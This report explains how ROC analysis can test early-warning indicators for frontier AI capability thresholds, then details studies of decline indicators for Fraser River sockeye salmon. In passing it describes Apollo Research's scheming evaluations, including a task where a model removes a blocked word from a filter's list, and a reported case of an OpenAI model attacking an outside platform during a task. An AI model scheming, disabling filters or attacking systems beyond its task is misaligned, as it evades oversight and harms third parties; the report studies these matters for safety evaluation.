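# Testing early-warning indicators for AI capability thresholds against what happened later

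## Capability thresholds, warning indicators and ROC analysis

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems decide in advance what level of ability will require stronger safeguards. The companies, and the governments that oversee them, also want to know when a system is getting close to that level, so they watch early-warning indicators, such as a score on a set of tests or how fast scores have risen over the past year. Many such indicators exist for AI, but evidence on how often they would have been right is much harder to find.

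Researchers in other fields get that evidence from receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War to judge how well a receiver detected enemy objects, and doctors and weather forecasters later adopted it. The analyst takes past cases with known outcomes, works out what the indicator showed at the time, and counts the correct and false warnings.

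### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator treats a system as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines thresholds as capabilities at which a model "may pose unacceptable levels of risk to society" without mitigation.

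In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to depend on. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions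 mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum attributes part of the difficulty of estimating risk to a lack of historical data, which also makes it harder to test any warning.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 announcement by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the policy's underlying logic as if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a given level of ability, for example in biology that could help someone make a weapon, stricter safeguards follow. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, keeps the thresholds but separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone.

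Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and carry the work through from design to dissemination. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do if it had only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, likewise measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The reference year is fixed because, if the comparison moved forward with the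 public tools, each new model would seem to add little, even if the total increase over the years had become dangerous.

The wording still leaves room for argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's text, points out that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

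Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). That is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, because twice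 the input need not yield twice the progress.

Developers want notice before a model reaches this threshold because the safeguards that go with it take time to build. Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects and a system for logging and analysing all critical AI development activity in the company. It recommends that the industry have security good enough to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from the strongest plausible thieves. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach, in which developers prepare mitigations based on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. They also think it plausible that automated research will speed up progress so much that people have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

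On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will grow without large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Every indicator depends on this assumption, because a warning based on earlier models would miss an ability that left no trace in them.

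### Level, extent and rate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists leading indicators of emerging capabilities among the things developers should consider when planning tests. There are three kinds of indicator, which differ in how they use past evidence.

A present-level indicator uses no history. One candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve.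 Loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure the effects of later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

The extent of change is the total change from a historical baseline to the present. The recent rate of change is the speed of change over a short window that ends at the present. These two can disagree completely, even for systems at the same level. Take two invented companies whose best models both score 150 today:

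| | Score at baseline date | Score a year ago | Score now | Extent of change | Recent rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 110 | 146 | 150 | 40 points | 4 points a year |
| Company B | 140 | 141 | 150 | 10 points | 9 points a year |

Company A has changed more since the baseline date but made most of its gains long ago, while company B has improved faster recently. An observer will therefore worry about A when tracking total change and about B when tracking the recent rate. If the baseline date is moved forward to last year, B also shows the larger total change.

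*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a limit for AI research of five times a baseline rate of growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 161 on the company's own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks from the public one. The paper compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and scored 145. It excludes a later model because less than three months separated that model from Mythos. The calculated growth rate is about 2.66 times the baseline, well under the limit. This ratio depends on past data both for the period measured and for the baseline rate, so a different comparison model or baseline would have changed it.

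### The retrospective test

Choosing between such indicators requires a record of cases. The method is modelled on a conservation biology study that scored twenty indicators of decline in Fraser River sockeye salmon against what later happened to the populations.

The analyst first defines the later status, which is the outcome that decides whether a warning was right, and sets a forecast window within which it must occur. For AI, this might be "the developer's best model crosses the threshold within twelve months". The analyst then chooses a past date and computes the indicator using only data available on that date. Using scores that were corrected or recalculated later will make the indicator look more accurate than it was. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep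 the old scale, so an analyst cannot simply replace the original scores with current ones.

Next, the analyst records what happened in each case. For salmon this means counting fish, but for AI it may require access to a company's confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

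Suppose the records exist and cover eight past cases. Four turned out dangerous, and on the chosen date their indicator scores were 9, 7, 6 and 3. Four turned out safe, with scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The analyst now picks a trigger level, the value at which the indicator gives a warning. With a trigger level of 6, the cases fall into a two-by-two table:

| | Later status dangerous | Later status safe |
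|---|---|---|
| Warning (score of 6 or more) | 3 correct warnings (9, 7, 6) | 1 false warning (8) |
| No warning (score below 6) | 1 miss (3) | 3 correct negatives (4, 2, 1) |

The true positive rate is the share of dangerous cases that triggered a warning, here 3/4. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that triggered one, here 1/4.

A trigger level of 6 was an arbitrary choice, so the analyst tries the others too. Lowering the trigger level catches more dangerous cases and more safe ones:

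| Trigger level | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| above 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these points with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the indicator never gives a warning, to the top right, where it always does. A perfect indicator's curve passes through the top left corner, while the curve of an indicator that does no better than chance stays near the diagonal.

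The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. In the example, the curve has heights of 1/4, 3/4, 1 and 1 over four strips, each 1/4 wide, so the area is (1/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 1) × 1/4 = 0.75. More usefully, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Four dangerous and four safe cases make 16 pairs. The dangerous case with a score of 9 outranks all four safe cases, those with scores of 7 and 6 outrank three each, and the one with a score of 3 outranks two, so 12 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, which again gives 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair. An AUC of 0.5 means the indicator ranks cases no better than chance, and an AUC well below 0.5 means it ranks them backwards, so reversing it would help.

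Eight cases is a very small sample. There are 70 ways to distribute four dangerous cases among eight ranks, and 12 of them give an AUC of 0.75 or more. An indicator that ranked the cases at random would therefore reach that AUC about 17% of the time.

### Base rates, lead time, calibration and cost

The example has equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases, which real records seldom do, and neither the ROC curve nor the AUC changes with the proportion of dangerous cases. At the trigger level of 6, the true positive rate is 3/4 and the false positive rate is 1/4. If those rates hold for 1,000 cases of which 2% are dangerous, the indicator gives warnings for 15 of the 20 dangerous cases and 245 of the 980 safe ones. Only 15 of the 260 warnings, about 6%, are correct, compared with three in four in the original eight cases. For even half the warnings to be correct at this lower base rate, while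 still catching 15 of the 20 dangerous cases, the false positive rate would have to fall from 25% to about 1.5%.

Hospitals have had this problem with scores that warn of a patient's decline. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston, Escobar and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (the C-statistic is the AUC), put the frequency of such declines at 0.02 per patient-day, the same 2%. They recommend that anyone assessing a score before use report, at each trigger level, the true positive rate and one of three other figures: the share of warnings that are correct, the number of patients staff must examine to find one real case, or the expected rate of alerts. In the example, staff would examine about 17 cases for every real one. The advice also applies to AI, but the base rate depends on how the analyst divides the record into cases. Counting every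 month of every developer's work as a case will make danger look far rarer than counting only major model releases.

AUC also does not measure lead time, the time between a warning and the event. With a forecast window of twelve months, a warning eleven months ahead and a warning one week ahead both count as true positives, though a week is not enough to secure a data centre. Lengthening the window makes more warnings count as correct without making any of them more useful. An analyst can account for lead time by repeating the test with the indicator computed three, six and twelve months before the event, to see how fast the AUC falls. An analyst can also cap the false positive rate and report how early the warnings came under that cap. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of small trained networks, uses the second method and states that no earlier work on warning signals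 in AI training had done so.

The AUC also does not measure calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of danger turn out to be dangerous. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if every score in the example were divided by ten or squared. An indicator that gives two cases probabilities of 90% and 80% ranks them the same way as one that gives them 2% and 1%, but a government would respond differently to the two indicators.

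The relative harm of the two errors also has to come from outside the analysis. Suppose a miss does *w* times as much harm as a false warning, and take the same 1,000 cases. A trigger level of 9 gives 15 misses and no false warnings, for a total harm of 15*w*. A level of 6 gives 5 misses and 245 false warnings, for a total of 5*w* + 245. A level of 3 gives no misses and 490 false warnings, for a total of 490. The total is lowest at level 9 if *w* is below 24.5, at level 6 if *w* is between 24.5 and 49, and at level 3 if *w* is above 49. The AUC can't be used to choose among these levels, because all three are points on the same ROC curve.

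For AI, missing a warning and responding to one both have large costs, and there is no agreed figure for either. A missed warning about biological weapons could mean a catastrophe. Responding to a warning is also expensive, as OpenAI's recent measures suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that, after an OpenAI model attacked an outside platform during a task and as evidence about Astra came in, the company paused work on Astra and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

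### Evidence on frontier AI

A search in December 2026 found no published study that uses an ROC curve to test indicators of frontier AI capability against later outcomes. The closest is Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). Apollo evaluates AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. In May 2024 it built tests for two supposed components of scheming, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In one task, the model must write an email containing a certain word, which requires noticing that a filter blocks the word and removing it from the filter's list. In December 2024 Apollo released tests of scheming itself, which let it check whether the May tests would have served as a warning.

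Apollo ran the May and December tests on 22 models, 100 times per test, at three levels of difficulty. For each level, it paired ten possible warning cutoffs on the May tests with ten possible danger cutoffs on the December tests and calculated the rates of misses and false alarms for each pair. Some pairs produced few misses, but often almost trivially, as when the danger cutoff for scheming was 0.85. The easy versions of the May tests had some predictive value, but the hard versions had none or were predictive in the wrong direction, probably because they required a single unexpected insight that even very capable models lacked. Many models scored zero on the hard versions, so those scores could not rank them. Apollo concluded that the May tests were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing directly for the dangerous ability where possible.

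This is a useful check, but it falls well short of the full procedure. The same 22 models took both sets of tests, with no time between warning and outcome, so the check could not measure lead time. The outcome was itself a test score. Scores on Apollo's scheming tests correlated with general capability at only 0.41, against 0.82 for the May tests, and Apollo suspects that the scheming tests capture a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. If so, even a perfect measure of ability would have predicted the outcome poorly. Apollo published no ROC curve or AUC.

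*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* helps explain why nobody seems to have gone further. The project began as an attempt to forecast when frontier AI would reach particular milestones, but became an audit when the records could not support the analysis without strong additional assumptions. Data on capabilities could seldom be linked to data on resources, testing procedures changed over time, and many repeated observations came from a few sources. Repeated observations are a serious problem for an ROC test because ten scores from one programme provide much less evidence than ten independent cases.

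The available evidence comes from partial cases. Salmon populations and banking crises have records long enough for a proper ROC test of indicators built much like those for AI, but fish and banks may differ from AI in ways that would make the method fail for AI. For frontier models, researchers can compare published growth rates and company warnings with a handful of later releases. They can train small networks many times, including runs in which an ability never appears, but the abilities tested are simple.

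## Twenty decline indicators tested on Fraser River sockeye salmon

Records of sockeye salmon returning to spawn in parts of the Fraser River in British Columbia go back to 1938. In *Reliability of Indicators of Decline in Abundance* (2012), Porszt, Peterman and colleagues used these records up to 2007 to test twenty indicators of decline. They knew of no earlier comparison of such indicators using ROC analysis. Much of the detail here comes from Porszt's earlier master's thesis, *An Evaluation of Criteria for Assessing Conservation Status* (2009).

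Conservation bodies already used one of the twenty indicators. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) applies it as criterion A of its Red List of threatened species, which measures how far the number of mature individuals has fallen over the last three generations or ten years, whichever is longer. If the causes of the decline are understood and reversible and have ceased, a decline of 50% makes a species vulnerable, 70% endangered and 90% critically endangered. Otherwise the thresholds are lower, starting at 30%. COSEWIC, the committee that advises the Canadian government on endangered wildlife, uses a slightly modified version of the criterion.

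A false warning can restrict a fishery unnecessarily and use up scarce conservation money, while a missed decline can let a population die out. Earlier studies of sea fish had counted these errors at only one trigger level at a time, which gives a single point on the ROC curve.

### The populations and their counts

The test covers 18 populations, which Canada's fisheries department calls conservation units. Each is so isolated that if it died out, fish from elsewhere would be very unlikely to replace it within a human lifetime. The department estimates the number of spawning adults by surveying them visually, counting them at weirs, or marking some fish and checking how many turn up in a later sample.

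The life cycle of the fish makes these numbers hard to interpret. About 94% of Fraser sockeye mature and die at age four, so the fish that spawned in 1990 were mostly the offspring of those that spawned in 1986 and had little genetic exchange with those that spawned in 1991. Each population therefore consists of four almost separate lines. In some populations one line dominates, the next is 10% to 25% as large, and the other two are less than 1% as large. Such a population might have 100,000 spawners one year, then 20,000, 500, 500, and 100,000 in the following years. Comparing the first year with the third would show a 99.5% decline, even though each line had stayed the same size.

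To reduce this effect, Porszt and colleagues took logarithms of the counts for most of their indicators, and for nine of them also replaced each year's value with a four-year moving average. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which a single year with a very high count affects much less than it affects an ordinary mean.

### Five historical baselines

Two of the twenty indicators measure the recent rate of change, as the Red List does. They fit a line to the last three generations, or 12 years, and use its slope. The other eighteen measure the extent of change from a historical baseline, of which there are five kinds:

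| Historical baseline | Group | Number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the record | Early baseline | 4 |
| Highest of the first five counts | Early baseline | 2 |
| Geometric mean of the first four-year generation | Early baseline | 5 |
| Highest count in any year | Recorded maximum | 2 |
| Highest geometric mean of any 12-year period | Recorded maximum | 5 |

Indicators that share a baseline differ in whether they use smoothed data and in how they measure current abundance. Some use the value of a fitted line, some use the mean of a recent generation, and two use a single raw count. The fitted lines come from robust regression, which gives outlying years less weight. Two of the first-year indicators compare each year only with years in the same cycle line, so that a dominant year is never compared with a weak one.

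These choices can produce opposite warnings from the same record. Here are two invented populations, each with five generations of data:

| Generation means | Change from first generation | Change over last three generations | Change from maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 40, 42, 40 | −60% | 0% | −60% |
| 50, 70, 100, 80, 60 | +20% | −40% | −40% |

At a trigger level of 30%, an early baseline gives a warning for the first population only, the recent rate for the second only, and the recorded maximum for both. Which of these warnings are right depends on what the populations do next.

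### How later status was computed

To measure how each population fared after each assessment year, Porszt and colleagues fitted a line by robust regression to the later spawner counts. They divided the fitted number of spawners at the end of the record by the fitted number in the assessment year, so a ratio of 0.7 or less meant that the population had declined by at least 30%. They ran the whole test four times, counting a population as declining if it fell by at least 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. If the fitted number fell from 50,000 to 30,000, the ratio would be 0.6, and the population would count as declining only in the 30% test.

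They also required at least ten data points after each assessment, so the assessments stop about a decade before the record ends. The forecast window therefore varies. An assessment from 1960 could have more than 45 later years of data, while one from the mid-1990s had little more than ten. A 30% decline gives the same later status whether it took 45 years (about 0.8% a year) or ten (3.5% a year).

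In her thesis, Porszt first scored the indicators against a fixed window of the next three generations, or 12 years, and most of the AUCs came out between 0.5 and 0.6. She dropped this version because ranking indicators makes little sense when none of them does much better than chance. This seriously limits the published result, because the better indicators had some value for predicting where a population was heading over the rest of the record, often several decades, but very little for predicting the next 12 years. Porszt also chose the longer outcome after seeing how the indicators performed on both, and a long outcome may favour indicators that measure long declines.

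After determining later status, Porszt and colleagues varied each indicator's trigger level from a 0% to a 100% decline. In the thesis, the range also includes increases, to complete the ROC curve. They counted each population in each year as one case and added up the correct and false warnings across all cases. Neighbouring years of one population share most of their data, so the number of independent cases is far smaller than the total.

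### Results

The table gives each indicator's median AUC over the four definitions of later status. The numbers in brackets are the study's own labels.

| Indicator | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Extent of decline from the first generation, smoothed (13) | 0.77 |
| Rate of decline over three generations, smoothed (2) | 0.66 |
| Rate of decline over three generations, unsmoothed (1) | 0.60 |
| Extent of decline from a recorded maximum (seven indicators) | 0.29 to 0.59 |

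Indicator 13, one of the best, compares the mean of the current generation with the mean of the first. It uses non-overlapping four-year blocks, so it gives a new value only once per generation.

The smoothed recent-rate indicator, a common form of the Red List criterion, ranked tenth out of twenty. All nine indicators above it used an early baseline, and neither recent-rate indicator reached the top five under any definition of later status. But in the thesis's ranking, two early-baseline indicators came just below the smoothed recent rate, one using raw counts and the other unsmoothed generation means. The seven indicators with a maximum baseline ranked lowest.

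Porszt and colleagues suspect that early baselines did better because salmon numbers vary so much. A slow decline that is obvious over 50 years may not show up in the latest 12, when a few good or bad years can determine the slope.

The thesis also shows what happened at particular trigger levels. Its best curve belongs to indicator 11, which is the same as indicator 13 except that it moves forward one year at a time. At the six sites with the most reliable counts, and with later status set at a 30% decline, it had an AUC of 0.9:

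| Trigger level | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% decline | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 30% decline | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 80% increase | 0.84 | 0.22 |

At a trigger level of 90%, a very good indicator missed 89% of the declines. Lowering the level to 30% caught most of them and added almost no false warnings. Total error was smallest at a trigger level of only 10%, well below the levels that conservation bodies use. The trigger level in the last row would produce a warning for every population that had failed to grow by at least 80%, which Porszt calls inappropriate. But a manager who wanted to miss no more than 16% of declines would have to use that level and accept false warnings for 22% of the populations that were not declining.

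### Why a recorded maximum can do worse than chance

An AUC of 0.29 means that the populations furthest below their peak tended to do better afterwards than those that had fallen least.

According to the study, part of the reason is that some populations peaked late, leaving fewer than ten counts after the peak, so these indicators had fewer usable cases than the others. Having few cases makes an AUC unstable but does not by itself push it below 0.5. Porszt adds that a peak may date from an unusually productive period in the ocean climate, which would make it a poor guide to what the population can sustain.

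Regression to the mean is another plausible cause, though this is an interpretation that the study did not test. Record highs and very low years are usually due partly to chance. Populations far below their peak will include many at a temporary low, so the largest declines from the maximum will often come just before an increase. The first generation on record is a different kind of baseline because it was not chosen for being high.

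The selection of cases may have made this worse, though this is also an interpretation. The baseline was the highest value in the whole record, and the thesis describes computing these indicators only for later years, so none of those years could exceed the baseline. A population at 90% of its highest count could rise by at most 11%, while one at 20% could grow fivefold. This biases the test towards finding later declines among the populations that had fallen least. Someone watching the river in 1970 could not have known that a peak in 1965 would not be exceeded for the rest of the century. A fairer test would compare each year with the highest count up to that point and include the years before the final peak.

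### The fall in fishing after 1995

Reduced fishing could also make an earlier warning of decline look false, because it let more of the returning fish spawn. Fishers caught an average of 76% of the returning sockeye each year from 1952 to 1994, and 40% from 1995 to 2006, after managers had become more concerned about conservation. They catch the fish on the way to the spawning grounds, so, ignoring other deaths, the number that spawned rose from 24 to 60 of every 100 returning fish. A population could therefore lose half its returning fish and still have 25% more spawners.

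Porszt and colleagues repeated the test with only the data from before 1995. The ranking stayed broadly the same, with indicators 13 and 11 at the top. In the thesis, most AUCs changed by 0.03 to 0.12, but those of four maximum-baseline indicators rose by 0.21 to 0.41. Two of these, which compare smoothed generation means with the best 12-year period, moved up to third and seventh place. Much of the maximum baseline's poor performance therefore seems to come from the change in fishing, but the case for early baselines over the recent rate does not depend on that change.

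The researchers could not adjust for fishing year by year, because nobody had good estimates of the harvest from each population. They think the ranking held up because managers set catches for whole groups of populations that migrate at the same time, and the populations within a group rise and fall fairly independently.

Warnings are hard to test because people respond to them. In *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, a review of the Red List criteria, Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026) point out that listing a species can lead to action that saves it, so its survival does not show that the listing was wrong. They accept tests on past cases only if nobody had publicly declared the species threatened during the period tested. A test of AI indicators would face the same problem if a developer slowed down after a warning.

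### Smoothing and better counts

Smoothing raised the AUC of the indicators by 0.04 to 0.29. The thesis records one exception, the pair that measures decline from the highest single year. The two recent-rate indicators differ only in whether the data were smoothed, and the smoothed version scored 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the unsmoothed one. Porszt and colleagues think smoothing helped because it removed large swings and made the underlying trend easier to see.

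Most AUCs also rose when the researchers used only the six sites with weirs or mark-and-recapture estimates, which give more accurate counts. The order of the indicators changed little, though indicator 11 rose from fourth place to first and indicator 13 slipped to second. The maximum-baseline indicators stayed at the bottom, and the thesis reports median AUCs as low as 0.07 for some of them, which is close to a perfectly reversed ranking. Noisy counts therefore probably don't explain their failure, although with only six sites, one or two populations could have a large effect.

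### Declines hidden by pooling

Managers set catches for four groups of Fraser sockeye according to when the fish migrate. The IUCN's 2008 assessment used an even larger unit, which it called subpopulation 68. Porszt and colleagues computed indicator 13 for these groups and for the separate populations inside them, with COSEWIC's trigger levels of 30% for threatened and 50% for endangered. The table counts the years with a warning at either level:

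| Group | Populations in the group | Years with a warning for the group | Years with a warning for at least one population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation 68 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Early Stuart | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Early Summer | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Summer | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 3 | 1 | 15 |

In two of the fifteen years, two populations in the Late group were in the endangered range. The group as a whole received a warning only in 2003. Pooling the populations therefore hid declines, but the comparison does not include later status, so it can't show whether the hidden warnings were correct.

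An example in IUCN (2024), the current guidelines for Red List assessors, shows the arithmetic behind this. An invented species lives in three oceans. Its numbers fall from 10,000 to 5,000 in the Pacific and from 12,000 to 2,000 in the Indian Ocean, and rise from 8,000 to 9,000 in the Atlantic. The total falls by 47%, which is the correct figure for the species, but the Indian Ocean population falls by 83%. If the Atlantic population had grown by another 14,000, the total would not have fallen. In the same way, an AI capability index that averages many benchmarks could hide a sharp rise in one dangerous ability.

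The IUCN later split subpopulation 68 into smaller units. Under its guidelines, assessors must estimate the reduction in each subpopulation separately and then average the results, weighted by each subpopulation's size at the start of the period. They may not draw conclusions about a species from a single subpopulation, except in special cases, such as when that subpopulation was by far the largest.

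### Limits of the study and current Red List practice

Porszt and colleagues do not know whether their ranking holds for species with other life histories, habitats or population dynamics, and they say the numbers may be specific to Pacific sockeye. They also note that ranking by AUC treats misses and false warnings as equally bad, which few managers do. They recommend that others test their own indicators on past records or in simulations before using them. A follow-up study simulated salmon populations to find out why indicators fail.

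Another limit is that the study defined later status by continued decline, not extinction. The researchers assumed that a population still declining is in more danger than one that has stopped declining. Yet if the invented population with generation means of 100, 60, 40, 42 and 40 stayed at 40 for the next thirty years, a warning based on its 60% decline would count as false, even though it never recovered. The researchers therefore suggest testing several indicators together, including the absolute number of fish.

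The Red List has performed better in tests against actual extinctions. Akçakaya and colleagues describe one in which assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using only data from before the extinction. The assessors put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, although they often interpreted the same evidence differently. That test used all the Red List criteria, including those based on range and population size, so it does not contradict the salmon result for criterion A.

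IUCN now advises that fitting a trend to more than three generations of data may give a more representative estimate, especially when numbers fluctuate widely, and cites the salmon study for this. The reported reduction must still cover only the latest three generations or ten years. In the guidelines' example, the assessor fits a line to counts from 1900 to 2000, then uses that line to estimate the decline from 1920 to 2000.

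For the invented population above, an exponential curve fitted to all five generation means falls by about 35% between the third and the fifth, although both of those means are 40. Under the guidelines, however, a fitted line must match the data well, and an assessor with evidence that the trend has changed should instead compare average numbers at the start and end of the period, which gives a decline of zero. At a trigger level of 30%, the warning would depend on whether the assessor believed that the decline had really stopped.

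IUCN also guards against a moving baseline by requiring assessors to use the generation length from before the disturbance. Fishing tends to remove older animals, which shortens the average generation and with it the three-generation window. A shorter window would show a smaller decline, which could justify more fishing.

A separate measure, the IUCN Green Status of Species, now covers declines that began before the window by describing how far a species is from full recovery. As Akçakaya and colleagues explain, the Red List measures current extinction risk, so a species can be listed as Least Concern and still be severely depleted compared with an older baseline. The Red List criteria have not changed since 2001, partly to keep assessments comparable over time. According to the review, a major change would require evidence linking any new measure to extinction within 10 to 100 years, taking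 both kinds of error into account. The review reports no known proposal that meets all its conditions.

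## Simulated salmon populations and the reasons indicators fail

The Fraser River records contain only one history for each population, and researchers cannot use them to tell a bad year for the fish from an inaccurate count. *Reliable Identification of Declining Populations in an Uncertain World* (d'Eon-Eggertson, Dulvy and Peterman, 2014) therefore used simulated sockeye populations. In a simulation, researchers know the true number of fish in every year, can choose how much noise to add, and can repeat the same conditions hundreds of times. Dulvy and Peterman had also worked on the test with real records.

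### The model

The model follows the four-year life cycle of the fish:

S(t+4) = a × S(t) × e^(−b × S(t) + ε(t))

Here S(t) is the number of spawners in year t, and S(t+4) is the number of their offspring that return to spawn four years later. The productivity *a* is the number of returning spawners per parent when fish are few, after losses to fishing and the journey upriver. The crowding term *b* reduces that number as the population grows, and the researchers set it at 1/100,000. The last term, ε(t), stands for good and bad years.

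Each simulated population had its own value of *a*, which the researchers drew from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Real populations are more productive. In an earlier thesis version of the study, d'Eon-Eggertson (2013), in *Reliably Diagnosing Fraser River Sockeye Salmon Declines in a Variable World*, calculated a mean of about 1.9 from 37 North American populations after allowing for fishing, but lowered it to 1 to get more declining populations. Without noise, a population that starts with 50,000 spawners a year would change as follows between years 9–12 and years 73–76:

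| Productivity *a* | Change in spawners |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | −98% |
| 1.0 | −79% |
| 1.3 | −24% |

The third population falls only because it starts above the level at which it settles, about 26,000.

The model has two kinds of noise. Process variation is real variation in how well the fish survive and breed:

ε(t) = φ × ε(t−1) + u(t)

Here u(t) is a random number with a mean of zero and a variance of σu², and φ is the autocorrelation, or how much of one year's good or bad luck carries over to the next. The main results use φ = 0, so that each year's luck is independent. Observation error is a mistake in the count:

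S(observed) = S(t+4) × e^v(t)

Here v(t) is another random number with a mean of zero, and its variance is σv².

A low salmon count can reflect a real drop in the population or a counting error, but only a real drop leaves fewer fish to spawn. Suppose 40,000 fish would return in an average year. If poor conditions at sea cut this to 20,000, the next generation starts from 20,000 spawners, whereas it still starts from 40,000 if they all return and surveyors miss half of them. AI models' scores also vary for both reasons, because real progress is uneven and a short test measures it imprecisely.

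A variance of 0.01 corresponds to typical swings of about 10%. At 0.3, a typical swing multiplies or divides the number of fish by about 1.7, and at 0.5 by about 2. To show that these levels are realistic, d'Eon-Eggertson's *Supporting Information* (2014) for the paper gives estimates from real populations. The table shows the median of each variance, with the middle half of the estimates in brackets:

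| Populations | Process variation | Observation error |
|---|---|---|
| 64 sockeye populations | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.6) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.12) |
| 627 records of many animal species | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.5) |

The second row comes from a slightly different population model, so the two rows are only roughly comparable. Still, real variation seems to be a bigger problem than miscounting for sockeye, while the reverse seems true for animals in general.

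### 500 runs of 76 years

Each run lasted 76 years. The first 12 initialized the population, the next 52 supplied the data for the indicators, and the last 12 showed where the population ended up. The researchers simulated 500 populations for each combination of noise levels.

To determine each population's later status, the researchers fitted one line to the true numbers of fish in the first 12 years and another to those in the last 12. They compared the fitted mean for years 9–12 with the fitted mean for years 73–76. In the main test, a population counted as declining if it had fallen by more than 90%. Using 50% or 70% instead changed the AUCs by less than 0.04. As in the 2012 study, each population in each year was one case, and the researchers tried trigger levels from a 0% to a 100% decline in steps of 1%.

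The simulation study also tested twenty indicators, but its numbering differs from the 2012 study's after the first four. Indicator 13 in the 2012 study, one of the best on the real records, is indicator 12 in the simulation study, where indicator 13 measures decline from the best 12-year period. All indicator numbers below are from the simulation study.

Indicators 19 and 20 are new. Like indicators 3 and 4, they fit a line to all the data since the first year, but they use it to calculate a rate of decline over 12 years instead of the total decline.

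### Short windows and noisy counts

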